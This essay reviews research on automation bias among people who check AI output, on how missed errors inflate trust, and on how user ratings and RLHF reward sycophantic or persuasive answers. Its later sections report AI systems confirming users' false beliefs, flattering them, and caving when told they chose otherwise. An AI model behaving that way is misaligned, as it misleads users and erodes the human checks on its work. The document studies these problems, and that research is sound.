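*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, compares how nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers dropped from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers gave 19 normal ratings both times. Nine readers are too few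 to conclude that enough experience protects people from automation bias, especially since very experienced radiologists were affected in the mammography experiment.

Radiologists make errors of omission too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked less often and for less time. This suggests that readers missed cancers partly because they saw less, and not only because they sided with the AI over what they did see.

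All of this took place in experiments, where no patient could be harmed. But *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study in which software misread heart tracings as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

### Doctors with language models

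A chatbot gives reasons as well as a rating. Examining those reasons might help a doctor catch the chatbot's errors, or it might persuade her to accept them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were given the unaltered recommendations, while the rest were given a version in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants looked at the AI's advice.

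Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given advice with errors scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases. Only half the patients in the second group came with incorrect advice, so the loss on those patients was presumably about twice the difference between these averages.

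The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether physicians without the training would have done worse. The comparison group received good AI advice, so we also can't tell whether physicians with the flawed advice did worse than they would have with no AI. An experiment with 223 healthcare professionals suggests that they might have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that correct AI advice greatly improved the professionals' decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

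A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 physicians trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations again contained deliberate errors for three of six patients. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each patient, a score and a traffic light showing how likely the advice was to be right. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

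The traffic light showed physicians which recommendations to doubt, something participants in the law-school experiment could hardly judge for themselves. Its colour was based on the average assessment of three other language models. This works well for errors that researchers insert, because the other models are unlikely to make the same ones. But when the model giving the recommendation makes its own mistake, similar models may make it too, and the light would then be green despite the error.

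The timing of the AI's recommendation may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds.

Some of the apparent deference in such experiments may be coincidence, because doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but in 120 of them the doctor couldn't see the suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's in 57% of cases where the doctor could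 see it (29 of 51) and in 40% of cases where it was hidden (19 of 47).

Doctors often make the same mistake as the AI even when its suggestion is hidden from them. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a researcher might have blamed automation bias for all 29 mistakes made with visible ones. The remaining difference of about 17 points is consistent with automation bias, but with so few cases it wasn't statistically significant.

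The doctors were also more accurate overall with the AI. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it, and they rated their satisfaction at 4.46 out of 5. The high rating fits the average benefit but does not reveal the 29 consultations in which both they and the AI were wrong. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

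The best evidence against widespread deference comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared notes by specialists who had a chatbot's help with notes by specialists who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the specialists weren't simply copying what the chatbot wrote. But the comparison could easily miss a few wrong diagnoses that specialists accepted, and the notes would also be similar if specialists had mostly ignored the chatbot.

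### How missed errors hide themselves

When a reviewer misses an error, she has no evidence that she missed it. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer reads them all and catches 20 of the errors. The other 30 look correct to her, so she concludes that the AI makes mistakes 2% of the time, when the true rate is 5%.

Her estimate is wrong because she read every output and assumes she would have noticed any errors, not merely because she caught too few. If she had carefully read only 400 outputs and found every error in them, she would probably also have found about 20. But she would have known to divide by 400, and would have got the right answer of 5%.

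Her estimate then affects how much checking seems worthwhile. Suppose each output saves her five minutes, and somebody, usually not her, later spends an hour fixing each error she misses. Over the first thousand outputs, she believes she has saved 5,000 minutes. Fixing the 30 errors she missed takes 1,800 minutes, so the real saving is 3,200. She thinks the AI is wrong only 2% of the time and doesn't seem to need such close reading, so she spends half a minute less on each of the next thousand outputs. This saves her another 500 minutes, but she now catches only 10 errors.

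| | First 1,000 outputs | Next 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by the AI | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 10 |
| Error rate the reviewer sees | 2% | 1% |
| Minutes she believes she saved | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Minutes really saved | 3,200 | 3,100 |

The AI hasn't changed, and she has lost 100 minutes by reading faster. But to her, the AI seems twice as accurate and her own work more efficient. The error in her self-assessment, e, has grown from 1,800 minutes to 2,400. If she describes her experience in a staff survey, she will honestly report an improvement.

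None of the experiments above followed reviewers long enough to see whether this happens, but there is evidence for parts of it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the public, quotes Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People seem to check less when they rarely see a mistake. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reviewed their own mammogram readings after seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. An AI's agreement can therefore make people surer of a reading without making them look at the image again.

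The flight simulator study is evidence against this reasoning. The students missed many of the aid's failures, so they should have overestimated its reliability, but they underestimated it. However, they had just heard a warning that the aid was imperfect, and they had used it for little more than an hour. A reviewer who has worked with the same AI for a year may have forgotten any such warning.

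The reviewer can correct her estimate if other people find the errors she missed. If customers report those 30 errors and the reports reach her, she can add them to the 20 she caught and arrive at the correct figure of 5%. Companies can also plant errors to find out how many their reviewers miss. Without such feedback, the reviewer grows more confident in the wrong number as she gains experience.

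### Rejecting good advice

The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed fictional patients. Half of the physicians could consult a language model. They scored 76%, not significantly different from the 74% scored by those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Aversion is one possible explanation for why access to the model didn't help more, since some physicians may have rejected good answers. Others may not have asked for them, or may have asked badly.

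Rejecting good advice can distort self-assessment too. Suppose our reviewer catches 20 real errors and also "corrects" 30 outputs that were right. She counts 50 errors in 1,000, which is the true rate, so her average error is zero even though 30 of the outputs she marked were right. Thirty of the AI's errors remain and she has added 30 of her own, so the finished work contains 60 errors instead of the 50 it would have had without her. She would remember the 30 bad corrections as proof that her review is needed.

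This kind of loss seems to be common. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better.

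Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), people working with AI did better than people working alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, based on 1,955 results. They did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, based on the 171 results that also tested the AI alone. Newer AI hasn't removed this loss, at least on average. The results vary enormously between experiments, so a hospital can't use these averages to predict how its own doctors will do with its own AI.

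According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, and made them worse when the AI was better. This is what one would expect if people can't tell when to overrule the AI. The article covers an essay in the medical journal JAMA, which argues that having doctors correct an AI's errors is likely to make care worse once the AI is consistently better than they are. One of the essay's four authors runs an AI health company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI, but the meta-analyses support the essay's general point.

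### When deferring is reasonable

These results suggest a serious objection to worrying about automation bias. If an AI is right more often than its reviewer, perhaps the reviewer should follow it and accept that some errors will get through.

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and a reviewer 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which is the reviewer on 19% of questions (0.95 × 0.20) and the AI on 4% (0.05 × 0.80). So the AI is right in about 83% of their disagreements (19/23). The reviewer should therefore accept the AI's answer unless she can tell from something about the particular case that it belongs to the 4%. If she always accepts the AI's answer, she will be right 95% of the time.

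I see nothing wrong with this as advice for getting the most answers right, and it would be unfair to call such a reviewer biased. But her approval then adds no information to what the AI already provided. This is a problem for anyone who treats her signature as a second opinion, including regulators who require human oversight, as the EU does in its AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name. An organisation can reasonably decide to trust the AI, but it shouldn't then count the reviewer as a safeguard.

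The objection is also weaker when errors are rare. Suppose a better model makes only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer still catches 40% of them. If she reads 200 outputs a week, she will find no errors in about two weeks out of three. Few people would keep reading closely if they found so little. That may not matter much while the model stays this good, since missing all 5 errors is better than missing 30 of the 50 the old model made. But part of her job is to notice when an update makes the model worse at something, and she may have stopped reading closely by then.

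Errors can also be correlated, and an accuracy figure of 95% doesn't show whether they are. One diagnostic AI might make mistakes at random, while another with the same accuracy misses every case of one uncommon disease. If every hospital in a country uses the second one, it will miss every patient who has that disease. Doctors have blind spots too, but these vary from doctor to doctor, so a second opinion may catch what the first doctor missed.

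The calculation above assumed that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's. Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors who couldn't see the AI's wrong suggestion made the same mistake 40% of the time. When people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors than you would expect from their own accuracy, even if they never defer to the AI.

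Finally, counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 changes to a company's software and gets 50 wrong, while an engineer working alone would get 200 wrong. An ordinary mistake costs $1,000 to fix, but two of the AI's mistakes let intruders into the customer database, at a cost of $1 million each. The engineer would have caught both. Following the AI costs about $2.05 million, and following the engineer costs $200,000, although she makes four times as many mistakes. She could prevent the two expensive mistakes by reading the changes that affect the database herself, before seeing the AI's assessment, and following the AI on everything else. To do this, she has to know which changes affect the database, but she doesn't have to be good at spotting the AI's errors in general.

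## What ratings and satisfaction scores record

A reviewer who misses an AI's errors may still rate it highly, so it matters what a rating measures. Suppose a woman is angry with her sister about a borrowed car. A chatbot agrees that her sister treated her badly and drafts a stern message. The woman gives the answer a thumbs-up and sends the message. A week later her sister has stopped speaking to her, and she regrets sending it. But without the chatbot she would have written something harsher and made the quarrel worse.

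Her thumbs-up records momentary approval, her reaction as she reads the answer. Her regret a week later is considered approval (or here, disapproval), a judgement she makes after seeing the results and thinking them over. The benefit of assistance depends on neither, and in this case it was positive all along. Considered approval rests on more information than a thumbs-up, but she still can't compare the results with those of the harsher message she never wrote.

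Companies mostly collect people's approval in the moment. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this works when people can judge success immediately, for example by checking whether an answer followed their instructions. It works less well for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where regret or progress may take weeks to appear. Companies could ask people again later, but they rarely do.

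User feedback can include some considered approval, because users, unlike annotators, can return to a conversation after acting on the advice. But users also choose which conversations to rate, while annotators rate whatever the company gives them. Anthropic notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad, so its thumbs-up data probably over-represent both.

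### Secretly swapped choices

A preference label is supposed to record a judgement that the annotator holds. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if their choice was reversed. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. After ten of these choices, a new page showed them an answer and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Six of these pages showed the answer they had picked, but four showed the one they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

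People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 91% pass. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people failed to notice 87% of swaps as they happened.

One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that said people had come to associate the planet Venus with the Devil. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer is a planet.

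The first choice may still have been useful, because the swap came after it. In a real annotation job, the company would have recorded the original choice. A shopper can compare two brands of rice, sensibly take the cheaper one, and not notice when the cashier bags the other.

Many participants seem to have had reasons for their first choice. In 69 of the 200 cases, their explanation described the answer they had originally picked, even though it was no longer on the page. In 42 cases the explanation matched the answer that had been swapped in, and in 71 it was too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"). AI models did most of this sorting, which required some interpretation.

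Some people also noticed more than they said, since nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Swaps may also have been easier to miss in this experiment than in professional annotation tools, which often keep both answers on the screen. The experiment tested 50 online workers on one kind of task, so the 91% is a rough guide to how often annotators would miss a swap elsewhere.

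Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when coin flips would have agreed on 50%. This result is less dramatic, but it is better evidence of the labels' quality. If every label, whether existing or from a participant, had the same chance of being right, and mistakes were independent, that chance would be about 67%, since 0.67² + 0.33² is about 0.56. However, some pairs may have no right answer, because people reasonably want different things.

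Developers could replace annotators with AI judges, but these have a different weakness. They can abandon a choice when someone disagrees, even with an accurate record of it. Wu calmly and falsely told fifteen models that they had preferred the other answer, and nine of them almost always corrected this. Wu also reminded models of their real choice and then said that the other answer was much better. Of the thirteen models that took this test in its proper form, the median one gave in 91% of the time.

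### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu next trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. The main measure was the margin, the average amount by which a reward model scores the preferred answer above the other. The margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one.

The standard accuracy test, which measures how often the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score, barely detected the change. In the small model, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

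The formula that links scores to choices explains most of this. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2. To fit their choices, answer 1's score must lead by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. If someone then reverses 20% of the labels at random, answer 1 wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons, and its lead falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. Answer 1 is still ahead, so accuracy doesn't change, because it depends only on which answer has the higher score.

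Halving the margin is therefore less serious than it sounds, at least when the wrong labels are random. But the rankings changed more than the accuracy figures show. With 30% of labels reversed, the small model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Roughly 12% of pairs went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points.

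Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The picks of the reward model trained with half its labels wrong were no better than random. That model's own scores for its picks still rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 8, even if the scores are unrelated to the answers' quality. A developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

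The scores from this model weren't entirely random, either. They tended to be higher for longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

Choice blindness reversed none of the labels that a company would have stored, so it would be a mistake to combine the two experiments and conclude that 91% of labels are corrupt. Companies also use much larger reward models than Wu's two, and the larger of those two tolerated about twice as many wrong labels as the smaller.

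### Satisfaction, quality and effort

Someone can be satisfied with an AI because it did good work, or because it was quick and pleasant to use. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) compared people's ratings with the quality of what they produced and the effort it took. In 184 sessions, people worked with an AI agent to plan a trip, analyse a table of data, or write a research paper's review of earlier work. In another 42, students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large set of chatbot conversations and present the result as a chart.

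A language model scored the quality of the finished work from 1 to 5, using a written rubric for each task. Two of the researchers also scored some of the work. Their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 for the first three tasks and 0.74 for the charts, while their agreement with each other was 0.81.

Imai and colleagues measured effort by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that people wrote, plus half the tokens that the AI produced, since reading is faster than writing. Among the travel plans with the top quality score, effort ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, a 70-fold difference. A company that looked only at the finished plans would consider these sessions equally successful.

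| What people rated | Sessions | Correlation with quality | Correlation with cost, at the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 184 | +0.03 | −0.24 |
| Quality of the outcome | 155 | +0.14 | −0.04 |
| Speed | 42 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Confidence in the result | 42 | 0.00 | +0.41 |

Satisfaction was almost unrelated to quality, but it fell as sessions became more laborious. It therefore gave some indication of how much AI helped, since AI is meant partly to save effort. Ratings of speed hardly reflected the extra effort, though a session with more text doesn't always take longer.

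Among students whose charts were equally good, those who had put more effort into a session were more confident in the result. Yet in this task, sessions that took more effort tended to produce worse charts (a correlation of −0.48). The students may have taken their own effort as a sign that the work was good. Physics students in the Harvard experiment made the opposite mistake and took their struggle as a sign that they weren't learning. People evidently don't interpret effort the same way every time, so a company can't simply correct for its effect.

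The language model's scoring errors are too small to explain the near-zero correlation between satisfaction and quality. Its scores correlate at 0.68 with human ones, so they would have shown much of the relationship if satisfaction had tracked quality closely. With 184 sessions, though, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.17.

A better objection is that the rubric may not have measured what the users wanted. A travel plan got full marks only if it named flights, hotels and restaurants for every meal. Someone who wanted a loose outline for a week in Spain could rightly be pleased with a plan that scored 3. The study also had no sessions without AI, so it can't show whether satisfied users gained more from the AI than dissatisfied ones.

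### Before and after people act on the advice

Ratings of real conversations show that approval can change once people act on what they read. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors who work at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The aim was to find potentially disempowering exchanges, meaning those that could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

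Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In milder, more ordinary cases, people asked whether a partner was manipulative and Claude confidently said yes, or they asked Claude to write a message and sent it word for word.

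Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Potentially disempowering conversations got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions.

The ratings changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened:

| What was at risk | Ratings when harm was only possible | Ratings when it seemed to have happened |
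|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

People who had sent a message that Claude wrote sometimes came back and said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They gave these low ratings after reflection, which suggests that a thumbs-up given before they sent the message would have been misleading.

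The method partly produces this reversal. The classifier often identified harm to values or actions from users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give low ratings. It identified false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from happy users. People who sent a message and were glad of it would count only as potential cases, as would people who regretted it but never told Claude.

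The ratings for false beliefs show that even considered approval can rest on a mistake. Someone who ends a friendship because a chatbot confirmed her mistaken suspicions may think about it for months and still approve of the conversation. She still believes the suspicions, so asking her again later would not correct the rating.

A high rating for a potentially disempowering conversation isn't always a mistake. Many people who ask for a complete message need one and benefit from it. Sharma and colleagues also had no ratings of the answers Claude could have given instead, so they can't conclude that users preferred the disempowering answers to better ones.

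They tested this choice with a reward model of the kind Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The reward model did not show the strong preference for such answers that the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. The prompts were artificial and the classification was noisy, so this is only modest evidence that developers can train a reward model that doesn't favour everything users like.

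### How people rate advice that flatters them

Controlled experiments can show whether people prefer the worse of two answers. In a short review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that none of the studies they examined had measured how people perceive sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

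In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and had been told that they were. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either supported or criticised what they had done.

People rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the supportive AI more and said they were 13% more willing to use it again. But it left them more convinced they were right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received supportive advice apologised or admitted fault, compared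 with three quarters of the others.

If these people needed to make peace, they rated the less beneficial answer higher, and this kind of error does the most damage in training. People could make this error without thinking the AI was on their side, since participants often described the supportive AI as "objective" or "fair".

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. Participants gave lower ratings when they thought an AI had written it, but the advice influenced their view of the dispute just as much.

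The evidence of harm is strongest for the imagined disputes, where an outside verdict existed. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to hold their position. There was also no neutral AI for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from support and how much from criticism. And people reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did.

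More specific questions might get more accurate ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 391 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one. People felt that the sycophantic AI gave them more care and recognition, which in a sense it did, but they rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. A company that asked only for an overall rating could have missed this. However, the ratings may also have been closer than in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues because a neutral AI is less unpleasant than a critical one.

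### Would more ratings remove the error?

One reason not to worry about this is that companies collect many ratings, so the mistakes of annotators who are tired or misread the question should cancel out.

Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of independent mistakes. If each rating is off by about 2 points at random, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by only 0.2, because random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. But if everyone also adds half a point for flattery, the average of a million ratings is still half a point too high.

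With comparisons, more annotators can even make the result worse. Suppose a company asks a group of annotators which of two answers is better and goes with the majority:

| Number of annotators | Chance the majority is right if each has a 55% chance | Chance the majority is right if each has a 45% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In the last column, something about the worse answer, perhaps its length or tone, makes people slightly more likely to choose it than the better one. A single annotator would still pick the better answer almost half the time, but the majority of a thousand annotators would almost never pick it.

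The experiments on sycophancy suggest that people share some errors in this way. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, people rated the supportive AI 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale (interval 0.27 to 0.66). Recruiting ten times as many people would narrow that interval, but there is no reason to think it would move the estimate to zero.

When Wu reversed 30% of labels at random, the small reward model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently. When Wu instead reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the model ranked 40% differently. The number of wrong labels was the same, but the errors in the second case followed a pattern, so there were no correct labels on similar pairs to cancel them.

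Checking a reward model against new labels won't reveal an error it shares with the original annotators if the new labels come from the same sort of people. If annotators wrongly prefer long answers, a reward model that also scores long answers higher will get a high accuracy score for predicting their choices.

Averaging can reduce some biases that aren't random. If conservative annotators favour an answer because it sounds conservative and liberal ones mark it down for the same reason, a balanced group will cancel out much of the bias. Averaging works less well for user feedback, because a chatbot can give each user a different answer. If a conservative and a liberal each get an answer that agrees with them, both give a thumbs-up, so the errors all favour agreeing with the user.

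Annotators may also be less susceptible to flattery meant for someone else. But people in two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the reply that took their side, even though they were only imagining the dispute. Annotators might make the same mistake if they try to see an answer as the user would.

### Would badly served users leave?

Another reason for optimism is that an AI company needs to keep its customers. If its ratings are misleading and its product gets worse, customers should eventually leave, whatever ratings they gave at the time.

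For this to work, people have to notice that the AI served them badly, blame the AI for it, and find a better one they would rather use. A programmer whose AI keeps writing code that crashes can do all of this in an afternoon, but someone whose AI encouraged her to fall out with her sister may blame her sister instead of the AI.

When people can compare AIs directly, many choose the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk to three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. These may all be sensible choices, since some people want companionship more than advice, but a developer would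 be wrong to count them as votes for the best adviser.

More experience with sycophantic AI didn't seem to put people off it. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, those who had the sycophantic AI talked to it every other day about topics like relationships and habits. They rated the conversations more helpful than people with a neutral AI did, and felt increasingly understood. They became no humbler about their own opinions and felt no better understood by other people. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. A user would have trouble noticing such a small difference, let alone tracing it to a chatbot. The trial was short, though, and people might tire of flattery after a year.

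Customers can even leave a better product at a higher rate than a worse one. Suppose two AI advisers each have 1,000 users. The flattering one gives bad advice to 100 users a month, and 20 of them realise it and leave. The frank one gives bad advice to 50, of whom 10 realise it and leave, but another 40 users leave because it annoyed them. The frank adviser does half as much harm but loses 50 users a month, compared with 20 for the flattering one.

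These numbers are invented, and real users do sometimes object to flattery. Anderson and colleagues point out that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming, and again when it became colder. The first complaint supports the market argument, but the second would push a company to make its model more affirming again.

The argument is stronger for customers who measure results. A firm that pays for a coding assistant can track how often the assistant's code fails and how long repairs take, and switch if another assistant does better. The firm's staff might still give the old assistant a higher satisfaction score.

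## What happens when models are trained on mistaken approval

A developer who trains a model on users' ratings makes the next version more like whatever those users approved of. Suppose a model can answer questions in two styles. The careful style is right 80% of the time, and users approve of 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The persuasive style is right 70% of the time, but users approve of 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

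| | Careful style | Persuasive style |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 72% | 66.5% |
| Wrong and approved | 4% | 18% |
| Total approval | 76% | 84.5% |

Training on approval therefore favours the persuasive style, even though 30% of persuasive answers are wrong and only 20% of careful ones are. Approval also becomes a less reliable sign that an answer is right, because 95% of the careful answers that users approve are right, compared with 79% of the persuasive ones.

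Training still rewards accuracy, but less strongly. Turning ten more of every hundred answers from wrong to right gains a careful model seven approvals but a persuasive model only three and a half, because users already approve most of the persuasive model's wrong answers. Which style training favors depends mainly on how many wrong answers users approve. If they approved fewer than about 32% of the persuasive style's wrong answers, instead of 60%, training would favor the careful style.

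### When training amplifies agreement

A model can win approval for a wrong answer by agreeing with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved under what conditions training makes a model do this more often.

Before RLHF, a model could respond to the same message in many ways, some more likely than others. If training worked perfectly, it would change the probability of each answer like this:

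new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is how hard the training pushes for reward, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70%. The reward model gives one point to answers that agree and none to answers that correct the user. With β at 1, training multiplies the probability of agreeing by 2.72 and then divides both probabilities by Z, so the model ends up agreeing 54% of the time.

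The first theorem in the paper covers any behaviour. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, it goes together with larger values of exp(β × reward). In statistical terms, the covariance between the two is positive. If every answer either agrees with the user or doesn't, the increase in agreement is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is how often the starting model agrees, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(β × reward) for agreeing and correcting answers. For the Great Wall, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or about 24 percentage points.

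The effect of training therefore depends on the starting model as well as the reward. If the model initially agreed 1% of the time, the same training would raise this to only 2.7%.

For light training, a second theorem gives a simpler condition. Agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under stronger training, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.5. Light training (β = 0.1) lowers agreement from 30% to 29%, but stronger training (β = 1) raises it to 71%, so a developer who tried light training first would not have seen the problem.

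### Which mistakes in the ratings matter

Reward models can learn from annotators' choices to favour answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues show that only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can create this preference. For each mixed pair, the probability P that annotators prefer the agreeing answer can be written as log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is zero when P is 50%. If the average log-odds over all mixed pairs is above zero, the reward model will score agreement higher on average. This is exactly true if the annotators' choices fit the standard formula that links choices to scores. If they fit it only roughly, the average has to exceed a margin for error.

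A reward model can favour correction even when annotators prefer agreement most of the time, because a few mistakes that nearly every annotator recognises can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of comparisons in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. Annotators choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly below zero, so the reward model favours correction.

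Annotators might prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sharing the mistake matters most when people rate answers to their own messages, as chatbot users do, but they have not tested this.

A study from Meta gives some support to the idea that people judge their own mistakes more leniently. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grade how far answers in three public collections of human preferences agreed with the user. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of this preference concerned true claims. For false claims about morality and relationships, the gap varied greatly. It was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote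 on answers to their own questions, and 3.4 points in a collection from Anthropic whose annotators imagined having written the requests. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This order fits the idea, but the collections also differ in their topics, models and instructions.

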